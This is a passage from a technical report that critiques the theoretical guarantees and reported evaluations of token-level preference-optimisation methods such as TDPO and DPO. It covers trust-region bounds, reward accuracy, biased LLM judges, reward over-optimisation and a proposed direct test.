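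and substitute this into the discounted bound of Schulman and colleagues. For KL, C is 2 and the inequality is Pinsker's.

The theorem gives no finite penalty at γ = 1, but the substitution also works in the finite-length bound, where the penalty becomes 2T(T − 1)/C times the largest f-divergence at any prefix. Changing the divergence measure therefore changes the constant, but the penalty still scales with the square of the length.

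The algorithm clips each token according to an estimate of the chosen divergence. In the best version, the estimate is the old probability of the sampled token times f(ρ), which is that token's contribution to the KL divergence. This does not enforce the premise, because limiting one contribution does not limit the sum. A contribution can even be negative, when the token becomes more likely. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 contributes 0.211, just under the threshold of about 0.22, so this version allows it too. Even if the KL divergence were within 0.22 at every prefix, the penalty for the 20,000-token responses in the experiments would be about 88 million.

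Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each combination of divergence and estimate. The best version averaged 41.5% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 39.0% for DPPO, 27.7% for GRPO and 8.2% for the untrained base model. On four programming benchmarks it averaged 59.7%, against 53.8% for DPPO and 52.4% for GRPO.

These gains probably come from giving rare tokens more freedom. The best version weights each change by the token's old probability, so it rarely clips an unlikely token, though a separate rule keeps ratios between 0.5 and 10. Similarly, training became faster when Qi and colleagues removed PPO's clipping only for tokens with an old probability below 10%. Loosening a poorly targeted limit helped in both cases, but that doesn't mean the updates satisfied the bound.

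### Improvement over the previous policy or the reference

If every update raised the expected reward, the final policy would have a higher expected reward than the original reference, because the gains add up. A bound that only limits the loss from each update gives a much weaker guarantee over many rounds. If each of 400 updates may lower the expected reward by up to 0.001, the total permitted loss is 0.4.

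Each update's trust region is centred on the current policy, not on the reference. Ten updates that each move 10% of the probability at a prefix, and so stay within a limit of 0.1, can take a token's probability from 1 to 0. The bound has no term that keeps the policy near the reference, and both Mao and colleagues and Cai and colleagues trained without a KL penalty towards it. The final model may therefore produce text far from the text on which developers fitted a learned reward. It may also score below the reference on the penalised objective J, even if every update raised its expected reward.

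Developers can check whether the final model beats the reference by sampling responses from both models on randomly chosen prompts and comparing the average rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, with rewards between 0 and 1, about 7,500 responses from each model are enough to show with 95% confidence that a measured gain above 0.02 is real. That number doesn't depend on response length or on how far the policy has moved. A trust-region bound requires much stricter conditions, and would be worth using only when someone has to approve an update before seeing what the new policy writes.

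## What the experiments measure

A direct test of an improvement theorem would sample responses from the trained model and the reference model, score them with the true reward, and compare the average scores. Only one of the main experiments on token-level preference methods comes close to this. The others measure how well a model ranks existing responses, how far it has moved from the reference model, or how often another model prefers its answers.

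### Reward on film reviews

Zeng and colleagues first tested TDPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on reviews, received the beginning of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for the continuation. Every 100 training steps, they recorded the average reward and the average divergence from the reference model.

This measurement is close to the quantity in the theorem because the classifier scores newly generated text and each curve starts at the reference model. At the same divergence, both versions of TDPO had higher reward than DPO, and TDPO2 had the highest.

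The improvement lemma cannot explain that ranking because it compares the new policy with the reference, not with DPO. At a given divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), no policy can achieve a higher reward than the sequence-level optimum, which is DPO's exact minimiser. If the curves are accurate, DPO's training must have fallen short of that optimum, and TDPO probably led because its training worked better.

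Zhang and colleagues later trained Ra-DPO, the risk-aware version of TDPO, on the same dataset and starting model. They reported how accurately the model ranked responses and how far it had drifted, but not the classifier's reward. Their lemma concerns a risk-adjusted reward, so a natural test would have been the average of the worst rewards, which they did not report for any experiment.

### Reward accuracy

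Reward accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which a model's implied reward is higher for the response the judges preferred. Guessing gives 50%. Zeng and colleagues reported accuracy for Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They also estimated entropy, a measure of variety, from 25 sampled responses.

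| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a forward KL penalty | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

The paper describes its metric as "accuracy of generated responses relative to chosen completions", which may not be the standard measure. If it is, and the accuracies were computed on the whole test set of about 8,500 pairs, each has a standard error of about half a percentage point. TDPO1's lead over DPO is then too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. TDPO2's lead is clear, but the improvement lemma does not cover that variant.

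Higher accuracy also does not necessarily mean higher expected reward, because accuracy depends on how a model ranks responses that someone else wrote, while expected reward depends on what the model writes itself. The bad perfect fit in the earlier three-response example always ranks the two compared responses correctly, but its expected reward is far lower than the reference's. Likelihood displacement can also occur while accuracy rises.

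Noise in the judgements limits accuracy too. If judges split three to one on every pair, even the true reward matches only 75% of their judgements. Every pair also counts equally towards accuracy, whatever the size of the difference between its two responses, so a model can gain accuracy on many pairs with trivial differences while misjudging a few with large ones.

For TDPO, the result also depends on which score the researchers use to rank the responses. DPO's score can make a perfectly trained model look inaccurate, as the following example, worked out for this report, shows. Suppose every response has two tokens, each *a* or *b*, and the reference picks each with probability one half. The rewards are 4 for *aa*, 0 for *ab*, and 3 for both *ba* and *bb*. At β = 1, the exact minimiser of TDPO1 has a DPO score of 0.05 for *aa* and 0.38 for *ba*, so DPO's score ranks them in the wrong order.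 Adding TDPO1's divergence terms restores the correct difference of 1.

Zhang and colleagues measured reward accuracy on the same dataset with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Their summary plots put TDPO2 below 60% at both sizes, compared with the original 67.33%, although different training settings may explain the gap. They describe Ra-DPO2 as almost always more accurate than TDPO2. But when they repeated one comparison with three random seeds, the two methods had comparable accuracy, and Ra-DPO2 trained more stably and drifted less.

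Less drift at equal accuracy is useful if the aim is to preserve a model's other abilities, but it is not evidence of a higher reward, since the untrained reference has no drift. A fairer comparison would vary β or the length of training for both methods and compare their rewards at equal divergence, as the IMDb test did. The plots also measure drift only at prefixes in the dataset, so a model could drift much further in its own responses.

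### When small models beat GPT-4 Turbo

Zhang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, to test models trained on Anthropic HH. The judge, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned by the OpenAssistant project, compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model's answer if both answers were equally long.

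| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 44.7% |
| PPO (offline variant) | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| KTO | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| TDPO1 | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| TDPO2 | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO2 | 52.1% | 55.7% |

KTO learns from responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The reported errors are 1.6 to 1.9 points for the unadjusted win rates and 0.4 to 0.6 points for the length-controlled rates. The largest gap between unadjusted win rates is 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 if the two errors are independent, so these rates do not separate any of the methods.

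The high scores are a bigger problem. According to this judge, Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters beat GPT-4 Turbo slightly more than half the time. In another study, Zhu and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 5.0% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before preference training and 9.9% after DPO.

Random mistakes by the judge cannot explain a 52% win rate for a model that deserves to win 10% of comparisons. If the judge recognised the better answer on some questions and guessed on the others, the model would score between 10% and 50%, apart from sampling error. The judge must be responding to something other than quality, perhaps length, position or a style like its own. A judge that could not distinguish the answers at all would also produce a win rate near 50%.

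Ra-DPO2's length-controlled rate is 3.5 points above TDPO2's and 11 points above DPO's, and both differences are larger than sampling error. The small error bars cover only uncertainty about this judge's choices, so they don't show whether those choices are right. The adjustment corrects only for length, so any other bias remains. The ranking would count as evidence of better responses only if a stronger judge or a sample of human ratings confirmed it.

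### Whether TDPO's advantage held

TDPO looks less effective in later papers that use it as a baseline than in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues compared it with DPO in five settings. In the first four, each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, picked the best and worst as a training pair. The fifth used existing comparisons and a model with no previous preference training. The table gives win rates against versions of GPT-4.

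| Starting model and labels | AlpacaEval 2: DPO / TDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO / TDPO | MT-Bench: DPO / TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 / 40.7 | 30.4 / 30.2 | 37.5 / 39.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.3 | 36.2 / 36.7 | 46.3 / 42.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 30.3 | 23.2 / 23.1 | 29.4 / 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.5 | 26.4 / 27.0 | 43.1 / 40.0 |
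| Llama-3-8B-SFT, existing comparisons | 9.9 / 11.0 | 10.2 / 11.7 | 19.5 / 15.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the two methods never differ by more than 1.5 points. The gaps on MT-Bench are larger and mostly favour DPO, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

In *TIS-DPO*, GPT-4 compared TDPO's responses directly with DPO's, and TDPO won slightly more than half of the comparisons in each of four tests. With LLaMA2-7B, it won 52.4% on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and 51.1% on Anthropic HH. With Mistral-7B, it won 51.1% and 53.2%, respectively.

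In the LLaMA2-7B results, eight of the ten entries in TDPO's row are identical to those for one version of TIS-DPO, so the table may contain a copying error.

*TokenRatio* reports average scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. TDPO averaged 58.41 with Mistral 7B, below DPO's 59.30, but 67.91 with Llama 3 8B, above DPO's 66.24. TDPO's largest shortfall was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where it solved 28.65% with Mistral and DPO solved 34.87%. These tests show whether training damaged other abilities, but they don't measure whether responses became better by the standard of the preference data.

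TDPO's advantage over DPO in diversity did not clearly hold either. Its entropy was far higher than DPO's in the original table, but in *TokenRatio*'s test on 100 prompts, both were among the methods with relatively low entropy and more similar samples.

TDPO seems about as good as DPO on recent models, perhaps slightly better on some tasks. Its large lead in accuracy has not produced a comparable lead in response quality. The later papers do not repeat the IMDb measurement of reward against divergence, so they do not refute the result closest to the theorem.

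### Larger gains from other token-level methods

Some later methods have much larger reported gains, but these do not come from the parts of the methods that the theorems cover. TGDPO, which lets some tokens move further from the reference model than others, beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard in the first four settings above. It also had a higher MT-Bench win rate than DPO in three of the four.

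The source of the token rewards can matter a great deal in TGDPO. In the fifth setting, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.8% with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with rewards from SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. This sensitivity is expected, because the solution of the loss depends on how the total reward is divided among tokens. Zhu and colleagues describe TGDPO as robust to the choice of token rewards. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the β of the DPO model that supplied the rewards from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the win rate only from 42.8% to 43.9%.

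TIS-DPO gives important tokens more weight. Its best version trains one model with DPO and another with DPO on reversed preferences, then estimates a token's importance from the difference between the probabilities they assign to it. This version won 79.3% to 85.4% of comparisons with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Removing one component at a time showed where the gain came from.

| Version, LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF | Share of responses classified as safe |
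|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7% |
| Without the KL terms | 95.3% |
| Equal weight for every token | 74.9% |
| Random weights | 21% |
| DPO | 74.4% |

The weights account for almost all of the gain. Removing the KL terms hardly changed the result, and *TIS-DPO* reports that they slightly sped up training without affecting final performance, much as in TDPO1. In theory, the KL terms in TDPO1 change the exact minimiser from the sequence-level optimum to the one-step policy. If such terms make no visible difference in trained models, the choice between these two targets may matter little in practice. The test is indirect because TIS-DPO's terms put the trained policy first in the divergence, while TDPO's put the reference first.

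TBPO, the method in *TokenRatio*, averaged 60.95 on the six exams with Mistral and 70.50 with Llama 3, using the better of its two variants for each model. On Anthropic HH, it had a higher win rate than the other methods under both judges, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, even though its responses were shorter. Using two judges makes the result less dependent on the biases of one, but two language models may share a bias. The test also had only 200 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

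*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) adds a penalty to the DPO loss. For each token of a rejected response, the method computes how much more likely the token is under the trained model than under the reference model. It penalises only tokens for which this value is far above the response's median, and the penalty grows during training. Ji and Wan report a win rate of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 70.2% for TIS-DPO and 62.8% for DPO, averaged over three runs. They do not compare against TDPO or name the judge.

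Their DPO score is 21 points higher than the one Zhu and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PairRM labels, so readers can compare methods within each paper but not across the two.

### When no single reward fits the judges

Even a perfect measurement of the modelled reward would not test the assumption that this reward is what people want. All the preference losses here start from a Bradley–Terry model or a closely related one.

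Circular preferences do not fit such a model, and the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people have them when choosing between gambles. Zhang and colleagues list conflicts between people's preferences, effects of context on choice, and biased perceptions of uncertain outcomes as sources of risk, but Ra-DPO addresses none of these.

Disagreement between groups can make the modelled reward misleading even if every individual follows Bradley–Terry. Suppose 60% of judges value the first of two responses 2 points above the second, and 40% value it 10 points below. By this report's calculation, the first response wins 52.8% of comparisons, although its average value is 2.8 points lower. If the reference model produces each response half the time and β = 0.1, the exact minimiser of the DPO loss produces the first response 76% of the time, which lowers the average value by about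 0.7. The theorem still holds for the fitted reward, but that reward depends largely on how many judges prefer each response and very little on how strongly the minority objects.

Careless labelling also violates the Bradley–Terry model. When Ji and Wan reversed 20% of their labels at random, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 8.7 points for DPO, 5.4 for TIS-DPO and 2.9 for their own method. If three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0, the better response in each neighbouring pair wins 73% of the time after the reversals. Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce those rates predict that the best response beats the worst 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 79%. The reversals don't change the order of the responses, so this kind of noise mainly distorts how far the policy should move.

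Automatic labels create the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues took the highest-scoring of five responses as the winner, so they labelled it as certainly better whether the scores differed by a little or a lot. As with any pair labelled only once, the loss then has no minimum, so theorems about its minimum don't apply.

The source of the labels can matter more than the choice between DPO and TDPO. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO's Arena-Hard win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 30.4% to 36.2%, while switching from DPO to TDPO changed the Arena-Hard win rate by at most 0.6 points in the first four settings. On AlpacaEval 2, however, changing the reward model made a difference of only 0.9 points.

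### Rising reward and falling quality

A learned reward can keep rising after the responses have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a smaller reward model, the score the large model gave its responses first rose and then fell.

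With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed approximately

d (a − b d) for best-of-N sampling

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models and more data postponed the decline.

DPO can be overoptimised even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in win rates for DPO and two related methods. In a more recent example, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct until the loss stopped falling.

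| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| DPO, usual settings | 41.7% | 30.4% |
| DPO, trained to convergence | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| SimPO, usual settings | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| SimPO, trained to convergence | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO, trained to convergence | 43.9% | 34.3% |

DPO performed best with settings that barely reduced its loss. Reducing the loss further removed almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and left the model below its starting score on Arena-Hard. This result is awkward for a theorem about the exact minimiser, because the model that fitted the training comparisons better wrote worse responses.

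The table does not identify the cause. PairRM may have ranked the wrong responses higher, or the model may have fitted the training pairs without learning a reward that holds for new text. Scoring the new responses with PairRM would distinguish these explanations. If the PairRM scores rose while the win rate fell, the problem would be PairRM's rankings. If both fell, the direct method would have failed even when measured by PairRM, the model that labelled its training pairs.

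TGDPO avoided the decline in this test, but its loss also levelled off much sooner. The converged models that Zhu and colleagues tested came from step 50, step 60 or the end of the first pass through the data, so they had less training in which to deteriorate.

Two 2026 results described earlier fit the same pattern. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation test, DPO's win rate fell steadily with further training. Qi and colleagues' online method kept raising its learned reward after performance on AlpacaEval had started to fall.

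### What a bounded error leaves

An improvement theorem can still be useful with an imperfect reward if someone can limit the error. Let r̂ be the learned reward and r the true one, and suppose that their difference always stays within a range of width w. A constant error does no harm, because it cancels when comparing two policies. Then

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≥ ( E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] ) − w D

where D is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over responses. D is at most 1, so the true reward rises whenever the learned reward rises by more than w. If the learned reward merely does not fall, the true reward can fall by at most w.

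If a policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, its learned reward must exceed the reference's by at least β KL(π ‖ π_ref). A divergence above w/β therefore guarantees a true gain. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

The guarantee gets stronger as the policy moves further from the reference because the calculation assumes the same error limit for every possible response. This assumption fails in over-optimisation, where the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar text. Neither high reward accuracy nor a small average error on the reference's responses establishes such a limit.

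Checking a sample of the new policy's responses is more practical, especially when the reward is pass or fail. Suppose an automatic checker passes 80% of the new policy's answers and 60% of the reference's. An audit finds that 5% of all the new policy's answers were wrong but passed, and 2% of all the reference's answers were right but failed. Apart from sampling error, the new policy is then right at least 75% of the time and the reference at most 62%, so the true gain is at least 13 points. This calculation doesn't need a bound on the checker's error for text that neither model writes.

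### A direct test of the guarantee

Experiments can test whether training meets the improvement lemma's condition and whether that condition helps to predict the gain. They cannot refute the lemma itself, because it is a mathematical identity plus a condition.

The cleanest version would be the kind of small task suggested earlier, in which researchers can calculate everything. With ten possible tokens and responses of six tokens, there are one million responses and 111,111 prefixes at which the model chooses a token. Researchers could assign each response a known reward and simulate judges who follow Bradley–Terry. They could then train small networks with DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 and, for each trained network, calculate:

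- the expected reward of the trained policy and of the reference
- the average advantage of the trained policy at every prefix, measured under the reference
- how often the trained policy visits the prefixes where that average is negative

The observed gain must equal the sum, over all prefixes, of the second quantity at each prefix times the trained policy's chance of visiting that prefix. If it does not, the code contains a mistake.

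The useful experiment would alter one ideal condition at a time and measure how the violations change. The researchers could reduce the number of comparisons, remove some responses from the data, shrink the network, stop training early, or replace the judges with two groups that disagree. If TDPO1 had fewer or smaller violations than DPO at the same divergence, training would be working as the per-prefix argument describes. If the violations were similar but TDPO1 still earned more reward, its advantage would come from something else.

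A second stage could use a real language model on the IMDb task, with the classifier both simulating the judges and scoring the results. For each prefix sampled from the trained model's text, the reference model would complete the response twice, once after adding a token drawn from the trained model and once from the prefix alone. The average difference in reward would estimate the average advantage.

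For rewards between 0 and 1, measuring that average to within 0.05 takes up to about 770 pairs of completions per prefix, and measuring it to within 0.001 takes about 1.9 million. The second stage could therefore detect large violations but not the tiny ones that can add up over a long response. Their combined effect would still appear in the difference between the two models' average rewards. Measuring that difference to within 0.02 takes only a few thousand responses from each model.
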